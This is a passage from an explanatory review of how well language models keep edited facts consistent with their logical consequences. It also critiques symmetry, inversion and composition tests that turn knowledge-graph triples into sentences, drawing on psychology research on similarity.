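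As in any rule test, the consequences count only if the model's answers agree with the premises, which here include the edited fact. If the model still gives Pierre as the husband, "Paris" is the consistent answer to the last question.

For some facts, the rules don't determine what should change. Under the rule that a mother's husband is her child's father, the edit makes Bohr the father of Curie's daughter Irène. But if Curie married Bohr after Irène was born, Irène's father is still Pierre. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar case. If an edit makes two people siblings, they should have the same father, but the rule doesn't determine whose father should change.

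### What edits carry with them

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) introduced RippleEdits, an early benchmark for testing whether changing one fact also changes the facts it implies. They took facts from Wikidata, wrote rules by hand for 54 relations, and asked about facts within two links of each edit. They counted only successful edits and only test questions the model could answer before the edit.

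On edits about popular entities, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model correctly answered 22% of questions about logical consequences after ROME and 57% when the new fact was in the prompt. These questions cover rules such as the symmetry of "sibling of" and the transitivity of "located in". Across all question types, when this model failed after a ROME edit, it gave the old answer only about a fifth of the time. Otherwise, it declined to answer or gave another wrong or unrelated answer. An edit can therefore disturb related facts without updating them correctly.

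Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, tested reversed questions separately. For example, after an edit that makes Paris the capital of England, they asked the model to name the capital of England, and also asked whether it was Paris. The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. AlphaEdit is a later method related to ROME, and IKE puts the new fact in the prompt along with examples.

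| Method | Edited direction | Reverse, naming the answer | Reverse, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7 | 0.2 | 34.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.5 | 0.9 | 30.2 |
| IKE | 98.0 | 51.8 | 76.8 |

The yes/no scores look better, but the right answer after the edit is always "yes". A model that had only linked "Paris" with "England" could also answer "yes", and the test has no false reversals to detect such a model.

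IKE's 52% is surprisingly low, since models usually reverse a fact easily when it is in the prompt. Here, though, the model already knows another answer. In most of IKE's failures on the reversed questions, the model gave that original answer, such as "London". An edit therefore tests both whether the model can apply the rule and whether a new fact can displace an old one.

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* reports that an edit designed to write both directions of a fact into the weights raised reverse accuracy from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA. But the method installs the reversed fact directly, so the model doesn't have to infer it.

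### Missing knowledge is not the main problem

Dong and colleagues checked whether models miss consequences because they don't know the other facts needed to infer them. They edited Llama 3 8B with MEMIT, an extension of ROME that can change many facts at once. The edits worked 99.8% of the time, but the model got only 18.6% of the logical consequences right. With a variant of MEMIT, the model scored 19.3% on all questions and 19.5% on those whose intermediate facts it knew. Stating those facts in the prompt raised the score to 33.1%.

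The proposed remedy, ChainEdit, applies rules outside the model. It mines them from Wikidata and has a language model judge which ones generally hold. When an edit triggers a rule, ChainEdit works out the conclusion and edits that fact into the model too. This raised MEMIT's score from 18.6% to 58.7%. Like the two-way edit in LLaDA, it makes the model's answers more consistent without teaching the model to draw the conclusions itself.

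Even explicit edits to the implied facts don't always work. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine existing methods, giving them a set of related facts to edit along with each main fact. On Llama 3 8B, the methods got 54% to 63% of the logical consequences right. The paper's own method, which plans the related edits together, reached 72%.

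Edits also spread to facts that should stay the same. In a separate analysis of GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, Huang and colleagues found that about 65% of the model's answers about such facts went from right to wrong, averaged across five editing methods. A high score on implied facts is therefore hard to interpret without a score on unaffected facts, just as a high symmetry score is hard to interpret without tests on relations that aren't symmetric.

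### A benchmark with mined rules

Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues automated the choice of rules and the writing of questions in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (June 2026). They started with about 1,000 questions from each of two editing benchmarks, MLaKE and MQuAKE. A program found the entities in each question and collected triples about them from DBpedia, a knowledge graph drawn from Wikipedia. AMIE3, a rule-mining program, then searched these triples for recurring patterns.

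For each original question, the researchers selected the rules that shared a relation with its triples. They gave the rules and triples to a language model, which wrote a question that should take several steps to answer. They then edited three sizes of GPT-2 and scored the models' answers to both the edited questions and the new ones.

The study reports a gap of "up to 24%" between edited and entailed facts. The figure is in percentage points of F1, which here measures how many words an answer shares with the expected one. "Cornell" for "Cornell University" has perfect precision but a recall of one half, so its F1 is 67%. The table gives average F1 scores on the MLaKE questions, in percent:

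| Method | Model | Edited facts | Entailed facts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 medium | 16.4 | 8.7 | 7.7 |
| ROME | GPT-2 large | 10.2 | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | GPT-2 medium | 15.2 | 0.9 | 14.3 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | GPT-2 large | 24.6 | 0.5 | 24.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | GPT-2 XL | 17.2 | 0.6 | 16.5 |
| Knowledge Neurons | GPT-2 XL | 1.3 | 14.3 | −12.9 |

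The largest gap comes from a score of 24.58% falling to 0.45%. In relative terms, that is a drop of 98%.

The edited facts scored poorly, which makes the gap hard to interpret. If an edit didn't work, a model that fails to give the consequence isn't violating the rule. In the row with the largest gap, only 7.45% of answers to the edited questions matched the expected answer exactly. ROME and fine-tuning produced no exact matches on MQuAKE. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues conclude that existing methods can accurately insert facts but often fail on their consequences. Their scores don't support the claim that the methods insert facts accurately.

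In the last row of the table, Knowledge Neurons, which changes the neurons it identifies with a fact, hardly installed the new facts but did far better on the entailed ones. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues credit it with good generalisation, but a simpler explanation is that many of the "entailed" questions don't depend on the edit. One sample question asks for Carl Sagan's occupation and expects "author", which a model could answer without any edit. Scores for the unedited GPT-2 models would show how common this is, but the study doesn't report them.

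Some of the rules and answers are also doubtful. One question about Sagan's occupation is based on a rule about pages that share a thumbnail image. Another question asks where Sagan studied and expects Cornell University, but he taught there and studied at the University of Chicago.

Mined rules are often tendencies. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016) notes that the rules AMIE finds don't hold in all cases and therefore carry a confidence value. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues illustrate their method with an edit that changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian. They expect her husband's citizenship to change as well, because spouses typically share one. But a husband doesn't become Australian because his wife does, so a model that left his citizenship unchanged would be right.

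### Relations that act like matrices

In *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) avoided doubtful rules by training their model only on invented facts. They created 1,000 families of ten people, linked by eight relations: husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister. Each family has 36 facts, written as strings such as "Ebony Scott Wall daughter Jamie Scott Wall". The training text included all 36 facts for half of the families. For the other half, the researchers withheld the 12 facts about fathers and mothers from each family and later tested the model on them.

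To complete "Jamie Scott Wall mother", the model has to reverse the fact that Jamie is Ebony's daughter. Jamie is also Cody's daughter, so the model has to use another fact, such as Ebony having a husband, to determine which parent is the mother.

The researchers trained 27 models from scratch, each with 206 million parameters. The models differed in their random starting points and in weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. Under weight decay, weights tend to stay large only if they keep reducing the model's errors, which can favour a general pattern over many memorised facts.

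All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly. Those trained with weight decay below 1 all failed on the withheld facts. At higher settings, some still failed while others were almost always right. For closer study, the researchers compared models that scored below 40% with models that scored above 98%. Each family has only three mothers and three fathers, so a model that identified the right family but picked the mother or father at random would be right a third of the time.

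### Looking for the rule inside the model

Kim and colleagues then tested three ways in which the models might represent a relation. The first was a linear map from one person's vector to the other's. The second was a fixed step between the vectors, as in TransE. The third was a bilinear score, in which a matrix M for the relation combines the vectors s and o of the two people:

score = sᵀMo

The score should be near 1 for a true fact and near 0 for a false one. RESCAL, an embedding model from 2011, uses this formula. DistMult is the special case in which every number off the matrix's diagonal is zero, so it treats every relation as symmetric.

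A full matrix can represent direction. Suppose a wife has the vector (1, 0), her husband has (0, 1), and the matrix for "husband" has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). The score from wife to husband is 1, and the score from husband to wife is 0. Swapping the matrix's rows and columns gives its transpose, which has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). The transpose gives a score of 1 from husband to wife, so it represents the inverse relation, "wife". The transpose of any relation's matrix represents the inverse relation, because sᵀMo = oᵀMᵀs.

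In the successful models, the bilinear score's accuracy at identifying the right person peaked at more than 95% in the middle layers. The researchers fitted the matrices on 125 families and tested them on 125 others, so the matrices had captured something general about the relations. The other two representations did about as well as guessing or worse on average, and the fixed step worked only for husbands and wives. In the models that failed, none of the three worked consistently.

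The matrices also satisfied the inversion and composition rules. The transpose of the matrix for "husband" picked out wives, and the product of the matrices for "husband" and "mother" picked out fathers. The second result is more informative because a bilinear score doesn't guarantee composition.

### Edits in the two kinds of model

Kim and colleagues next made 50 separate edits to each model, each giving a woman a new husband with the same family name. For each edit, they fine-tuned part of one layer on the new fact, then asked the model who the new husband's wife and children were and who the children's father was.

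Both kinds of model learned who the new husband was almost perfectly. The models with the bilinear structure usually updated the implied facts too, while the others almost never did. The models that updated the implied facts also kept more of the unrelated facts. The accuracy of the best bilinear score accounted for 94% of the variation across models in how well edits carried over to the implied facts (R² = 0.939).

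That figure may mainly reflect the difference between models that had learned the family rules and models that hadn't. It doesn't establish that the matrices cause the updates, because the researchers didn't disable the structure to see whether the updates stopped. Edits also worked best in the first four layers, before the layers where the bilinear structure was strongest. Kim and colleagues suggest that an edit has to take effect while the model is still forming the structure.

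The training text may have made reversal easier than it is in ordinary text. The researchers put all the facts about a family in one document and shuffled their order 1,000 times, so a sentence about Jamie often came before a sentence that began with Ebony. This gave the model practice in producing "Ebony" after "Jamie". A model trained on a single sentence about two unfamiliar people does not get this practice.

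Kim and colleagues say they don't know whether large models trained on natural text contain similar structures. The families in their study also follow the rules without exception. Each couple has one son and one daughter, so "sister" and "brother" are exact inverses, which wouldn't be true in a family with two sisters. Every mother's husband is also the father of her children, so giving a woman a new husband should give her children a new father. If a model trained on ordinary text were edited to make Bohr Curie's husband and applied the same rule, it would wrongly replace Pierre as Irène's father.

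## What is lost when a triple becomes a sentence?

A rule keeps most of what makes it useful as a test when triples become sentences. Its logical form is the same, so anyone who accepts that Peru borders Chile must also accept that Chile borders Peru. Its direction is also the same, so "Ruth is Lena's mother" implies "Lena is Ruth's child", but not the other way round. Testers can still apply the rule to new entities, including invented ones, and find a contradiction without knowing which answer is right.

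All of this assumes that each sentence means exactly what its triple does. In a graph such as Wikidata, every entity has its own identifier and every relation has a written definition. A sentence has only ordinary words, which can cause false alarms, where the tester records a violation although every answer is right, and missed errors, where the answers pass the test although at least one is wrong.

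### Names that fit two things

The triples (Atlanta, located in, Georgia) and (Georgia, located in, Caucasus) are both true. The first Georgia is a US state and the second is a country. They have different identifiers, so the transitivity of "located in" doesn't link the two triples. Written as sentences, the triples seem to share an entity. If a model accepts both sentences and denies that Atlanta is in the Caucasus, all three answers are correct, but a test that treats the two Georgias as one records a violation. The same test passes a model that has confused the two places and puts Atlanta in the Caucasus. Writing "the US state of Georgia" or "the country of Georgia" in every question fixes this problem.

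*Rethinking Language Models as Symbolic Knowledge Graphs* includes a benchmark that pairs well-known entities with lesser-known ones they are easily confused with. GPT-4 scored 6%, while RoBERTa, a far smaller model, scored 52.63%. RoBERTa's score equals 10/19, so it may be based on very few pairs. If two people share a name and the question gives only that name, no single answer can be right for both unless the fact is the same for both.

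The opposite problem is one entity with several names. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) asked models about symmetric relations such as marriage in both orders. They used up to six names for each entity, giving up to 36 versions of each question, and counted a fact as recognised if the model said yes to any version. This avoids marking a model as ignorant of a fact only because it doesn't know one of the names, but it also makes it very easy for a fact to count as recognised. If a model wrongly said yes to 5% of false questions, independently each time, it would accept a false fact in at least one of 36 versions 84% of the time. The leniency applies equally to both orders, so it matters less for comparing them than it would for measuring what a model knows.

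### Relation words with several senses

Suppose Omar is Lena's foster father, and a graph contains (Omar, child, Lena). Wikidata's description of "child", which Efeoglu and Paschke included in some of their prompts, covers biological, foster and adoptive children. Its description of "father" is "male parent", which doesn't mention fostering. A model could reasonably accept "Lena is Omar's child" and reject "Omar is Lena's father", and an inversion test would wrongly count this as an inconsistency.

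The obvious fix is to state the intended sense in the question, for example by adding "counting foster parents as parents". It's unclear how much this helps small models. In Efeoglu and Paschke's tests, adding descriptions raised the average score across models, directions and pairs of relations from 42.5% to 46.7% on one dataset and from 55.2% to 55.9% on the other, but neither difference was statistically significant.

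### Facts that were true once

A bare triple has no tense, but an English sentence needs one. (Elizabeth Taylor, spouse, Richard Burton) can become "Elizabeth Taylor was married to Richard Burton", which is true. The reversed triple can become "Richard Burton is married to Elizabeth Taylor", which is false because they divorced and both have died. If a tester uses the past tense in one direction and the present in the other, a model that judges both sentences correctly appears to violate symmetry.

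Using the same tense throughout prevents that false alarm, but the present tense causes another problem. He et al. turned every marriage between two people, s and o, into the question "Is s married to o?" A model that took the question literally would answer no for every marriage that had ended, and the study would count those answers as failures to recognise a fact.

Asking whether two people were ever married solves the timing problem for symmetry but not for composition, where each premise may have been true at a different time. A woman may have been married to a man who was mayor only before or after their marriage, so she was never a mayor's wife. Similarly, Immanuel Kant was born in Königsberg, which is now Kaliningrad and in Russia, but in 1724 the city was in Prussia. There is a good case for answering that Kant was not born in Russia. If every question specifies 1724, the premise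 that the city is in Russia is false and the rule no longer applies.

Asymmetric relations between events need dates too. The linguists Lila Gleitman and Barbara Partee note in *Symmetry and Symmetrical Predicates* (2020) that "Chris and Pat outran each other" can be true if it refers to two races. A tester who asks whether Chris outran Pat and whether Pat outran Chris, without naming the race, may get two correct yeses and count them as a contradiction.

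### Inverses with many right answers

A tester can turn the triple (Barack Obama, place of birth, Honolulu) into the questions "Where was Barack Obama born?" and "Who was born in Honolulu?" The first question has one right answer, but the second has many, including Nicole Kidman and Bruno Mars. If the answer key contains only Obama, the test will wrongly mark either of those answers as an error.

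He and colleagues explain this in terms of probability. The probability that a model names Honolulu when given Obama need not equal the probability that it names Obama when given Honolulu, unless the relation is one-to-one. Even a model with perfect knowledge, when given Honolulu, would have to divide its probability among everyone born there. They therefore ask yes/no questions about the complete fact, which for this example would be "Was Barack Obama born in Honolulu?" and "Is Honolulu the birthplace of Barack Obama?" A drawback of yes/no questions is that the model doesn't have to recall either name.

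Another solution is to accept every right answer. When a question asked for someone's parent, Jeon and colleagues marked either the mother or the father as correct if both were valid. This works when there are few right answers, but not for a question like "Who was born in Honolulu?", because no graph lists everyone born there.

People also tend to favour the better-known answer when a question is open. Amos Tversky notes in *Features of Similarity* (1977) that "leopard" is more likely to make people think of "tiger" than the reverse. Different results on two open questions may therefore reflect how easily each answer comes to mind, even if the respondent accepts the same facts in both directions.

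### Fathers, sons and daughters

"Omar is Lena's father" implies that Lena is Omar's child, but not whether Lena is a son or a daughter. A template that turned every "father" into "son" would ask whether Lena is Omar's son, and a model that correctly answered no would appear to violate inversion. Likewise, "Lena is Omar's daughter" implies that Omar is her parent, but concluding that he is her father requires the further premise that he is male.

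Efeoglu and Paschke treat "father" and "mother" as narrower versions of "parent", and say that their inverse pairs are not strict logical equivalences. That is acceptable when a model only has to choose the best label from a list. For a consistency test, the tester should use "parent" and "child", or state the missing fact as a premise:

father(x, y) ∧ female(y) ⇒ daughter(y, x)

Here father(x, y) means that x is the father of y. The inversion now has two premises, and the tester has to ask about both. If the names are invented or masked, the prompt also has to state each person's gender.

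### Rules with exceptions

Sun and colleagues' rule that my mother's husband is my father may fail for a stepfather, depending partly on wording. If Omar is Lena's stepfather, "Omar is Lena's father" may be acceptable in conversation but wrong in Wikidata, where stepfathers belong under "stepparent" according to the description of "father". *Rethinking Language Models as Symbolic Knowledge Graphs* uses a similar rule, that a father's spouse is the mother, which fails whenever the father has remarried.

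Exceptions can bias the comparison in favour of the worse model. Suppose two models accept the premises for the same 1,000 families, and the husband is a stepfather in 100 of them. The model that knows the facts about every family rejects the conclusion in those 100 cases and gets a violation rate of 10%, while the one that always applies the rule gets a rate of 0% despite being wrong about the father in those 100 families.

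The best fix is to choose a rule that follows from the meaning of the words, such as "a mother's mother is a maternal grandmother." If a tester wants to keep a rule with exceptions, known stepfamilies make good negative controls. Rules extracted from data need particular care. *Rethinking Language Models as Symbolic Knowledge Graphs* applied its 50% threshold to symmetric relations too, so it could have accepted a relation as symmetric even if it holds in only one direction nearly half of the time.

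One sentence in Efeoglu and Paschke's benchmark shows how much a triple can leave out. It describes Cilix, in Greek mythology, as a son of Agenor and Telephassa, "or Argiope", and a brother of Phoenix. The benchmark uses this sentence to test the relation between Phoenix and Telephassa, which it labels as child and mother. That label depends on ignoring Argiope and assuming that the brothers have the same mother, though they could be half-brothers. A model would therefore be justified in declining to choose a relation.

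### Is "similar to" symmetric?

Tversky argued that people don't treat similarity as symmetric. He tested this with 21 pairs of countries, each with one country more prominent than the other. For one pair, 66 of 69 Israeli students preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" and 3 preferred the reverse. Two groups of 77 students then rated how similar the countries were on a 20-point scale, with the order of each pair reversed between groups. On average, ratings were significantly higher statistically when the less prominent country came first.

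His explanation, the contrast model, describes each object as a set of features. Let A and B be the features of objects a and b, and let f measure how noticeable a set of features is. The similarity of a to b is then:

S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

The three terms cover the features that both objects have, those that only a has and those that only b has. Tversky proposed that people focus on a, the subject of the comparison, so α is larger than β. For example, let θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. If the shared features measure 5, North Korea's own features 2 and China's own features 6, North Korea's similarity to China is 5 − 1 − 1.5 = 2.5. China's similarity to North Korea is 5 − 3 − 0.5 = 1.5. If the question is how similar the two are to each other, neither is the focus, so α equals β and the scores should match.

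The effect on ratings is fragile. Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, asked 84 American students to rate pairs of countries and animals on a nine-point scale. When the countries and animals came in separate blocks, as in Tversky's study, the average ratings in the two orders were 5.48 and 5.39 for countries and identical for animals. There was also no asymmetry in a second experiment with different pairs. An asymmetry appeared only in a later experiment, in which the same people rated the pairs in both orders.

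Similarity isn't transitive either. In Tversky's example, Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba is similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar. The word "similar" refers to geography in the first comparison and politics in the second.

### A symmetric word in an asymmetric sentence

Linguists have replied that the asymmetry comes from the sentence, not from the meaning of "similar". Lila Gleitman and colleagues, in *Similar, and similar concepts* (1996), reproduced it for 20 words that seem symmetric, including "equal" and "identical". If the result showed that similarity is not symmetric, it would show the same of equality. "The least of the citizens is equal to the president" and its reversal must both be true or both be false, but the first seems to raise the citizen and the second to lower the president.

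According to this account, the second position in the sentence marks a point of reference. We say that a bicycle is next to a garage because the garage is large and stays where it is. The researchers tested the idea with nonsense words, so that people couldn't rely on knowledge of the objects. After reading "The zup is similar to the rif", people judged which was more important, more famous, older or bigger. On a scale from −1 for the zup to +1 for the rif, the averages were between +0.38 and +0.45, so the position alone must have produced the preference for the rif.

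Some of Tversky's evidence doesn't depend on sentences. In one experiment, people saw two letters in quick succession, one of them a standard they knew in advance, and pressed a key to indicate whether the letters were the same. They mistook the other letter for the standard 17.1% of the time when the standard contained it, as E contains F, and 12.4% of the time when it contained the standard. Sentence position can't explain that difference, so people may also compare things asymmetrically. But sentence position does explain why a reversed sentence can feel different while remaining just as true, which is what matters for a symmetry test.

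Human judgements collected for an answer key can easily measure similarity of meaning instead of whether a rule holds. Tanchip, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring symmetry in natural language*, gathered 400 sentences from the web, ten for each of 40 verbs, and asked people how similar in meaning each one was to its reversal. They cite earlier evidence that people judge "John met Mark" to be symmetric but "My sister met Meryl Streep" to be asymmetric. People were responding to the emphasis, because if my sister met Meryl Streep, Meryl Streep also met my sister. A tester who needs to know whether a rule holds should ask whether the reversed sentence must be true if the original is, not whether the two mean the same.

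The form of the sentence can also change what is true. "Gab kissed Anna" doesn't imply that Anna kissed Gab, but "Anna and Gab kissed" implies both. Testers therefore have to check the whole template as well as the verb. Gleitman and Partee sort relation words into four classes by combining the logical definition with a grammatical test, which is whether a sentence such as "John and Bill match" has a reciprocal meaning:

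| Class | Reciprocal in "John and Bill ..."? | Examples | If A has the relation to B, does B have it to A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure symmetricals | Yes | meet, match, sibling | Yes |
| Mixed symmetricals | Yes | kiss, hug, friend | Not always |
| Mixed asymmetricals | No | love, hit, admirer | Not always |
| Pure asymmetricals | No | father, taller, contain | No |

Only "meet", "match" and "sibling" in this table are safe for testing symmetry, and only "father", "taller" and "contain" are safe as negative controls. For the rest, the right answer about the reversal is "can't tell". One of these is "friend", which is often treated as symmetric even though, in ordinary English, someone can consider a person a friend who doesn't feel the same way. Zhu and colleagues could treat friendship as symmetric because they had made it so in their invented training graphs.

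### Is a model that follows human usage inconsistent?

What is lost depends on whether the question is about a fact or a matter of degree. "How similar is North Korea to China?" lets the respondent decide which features count. If reversing the question changes which features matter, the two ratings answer slightly different questions and don't contradict each other. The difference can still be undesirable. *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* (Uprety, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that customers who ask a shopping assistant how similar two phones are should get the same answer in either order.

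Their evidence that models share the human asymmetry is weak. They gave Tversky's 21 pairs to eight models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama, using three wordings and four levels of randomness. Of these 96 combinations, they report nine with a significant human-like effect that disappeared when one prompt contained both orders. At their 5% threshold, about five of the 96 would be significant by chance. Only eight of the nine appear in their results table, and three of those used the wording "how similar are [country A] and [country B]". Tversky's theory predicts no asymmetry for that wording, because neither country is the focus.

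The requirement that the effect disappear in a joint prompt is also doubtful. Uprety and colleagues assume that people who saw both orders would give equal ratings, but Aguilar and Medin found the asymmetry only when the same people rated both orders. In addition, a model can give equal ratings in a joint prompt by copying its first rating.

Marriage isn't a matter of degree, so human habits of emphasis can't justify a model accepting a marriage in one order and rejecting it in the other. He et al. found many such cases among couples in which one partner's names appeared at least 100,000 times in the training text and the other's at most 1,000 times. OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, recognised 71% of these marriages when the famous partner came first and 45% when the famous partner came second. When both partners were famous, the order made almost no difference.

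He and colleagues suggest that famous people are more often the subjects of sentences, so the model has seen that order more often. If so, the model is following a different human habit from the one Tversky described, in which people comparing two countries put the more prominent one second. Writers may well do both, starting a sentence about a family with its famous member and comparing a small country to a large one. Either habit can explain why a model answers inconsistently about a marriage, but its answers still can't both be right.

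### When "A is B" doesn't give "B is A"

The reversal curse is usually described in terms of "A is B", but this form covers several kinds of sentence. "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'" states an identity, so it can be reversed. "A golden retriever is a dog" states membership of a class, and reversing it would imply that every dog is a golden retriever. A comparison can change its meaning when reversed. Tversky observes that "a man is like a tree" suggests that people have roots, while "a tree is like a man" suggests that trees have a life history.

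"Ruth is Lena's mother" can be reversed in two ways. Swapping the two sides of "is" gives "Lena's mother is Ruth", which expresses the same triple. Swapping only the names gives "Lena is Ruth's mother", which expresses a different triple and is false. A program that creates test items by swapping names produces the false sentence.

Jeon and colleagues define a valid reversal as one that states the inverse relation. They warn that if the original fact doesn't support the reversed question, swapping A and B may instead test "inappropriate over-reversal", in which case a model would be right to fail the question.

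Suppose a tester swaps the two sides of 100 "is" sentences and expects a yes for every result, but 20 of the originals state membership of a class. A model that reverses everything scores 100%, and a model that reverses only the 80 identities scores 80%. With a correct answer key, the first model would score 80% and the second 100%. A developer who used the faulty test to choose between remedies for the reversal curse would favour the one that taught the model to reverse too much. BERT would have scored very well on the faulty test, because in Kassner and colleagues' experiment it reversed relations whether or not they were symmetric.

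Yuan and Vlachos's test would detect such a model because it includes asymmetric relations. But it has only two labels, and neither fits the reversal of "Ruth admires Karl", which may or may not be true. Adding such relations, with a third label, would also detect models that have learned to give a firm answer in every case.

### Rule by rule

| Rule | What transfers to sentences | What can fail | Control needed |
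|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | If "A borders B" is true, so is "B borders A" | Mixed tenses; words such as "friend" that are only sometimes symmetric; confusing emphasis with truth | Reversals of asymmetric relations, where the answer is no, and of mixed relations, where it is "can't tell" |
| Asymmetry | If A is B's parent, B is not A's parent | Events that can happen twice, such as one runner beating another | Reversals of symmetric relations, to catch a model that always says no |
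| Inversion | Swapping the entities and using the inverse word keeps the fact the same | Many right answers; gendered words; two words whose definitions don't quite match | The inverse word without the swap: "Is Ruth Lena's child?" when Ruth is her parent |
| Composition | Two facts that share an entity imply a third | One name for two entities; premises true at different times; exceptions such as stepfathers | Known exceptions, and chains that share only a name |
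| Transitivity | If A is in B and B is in C, A is in C | Words such as "similar" or "near", whose standard can shift along the chain | Chains of relations that aren't transitive, such as "parent of" |
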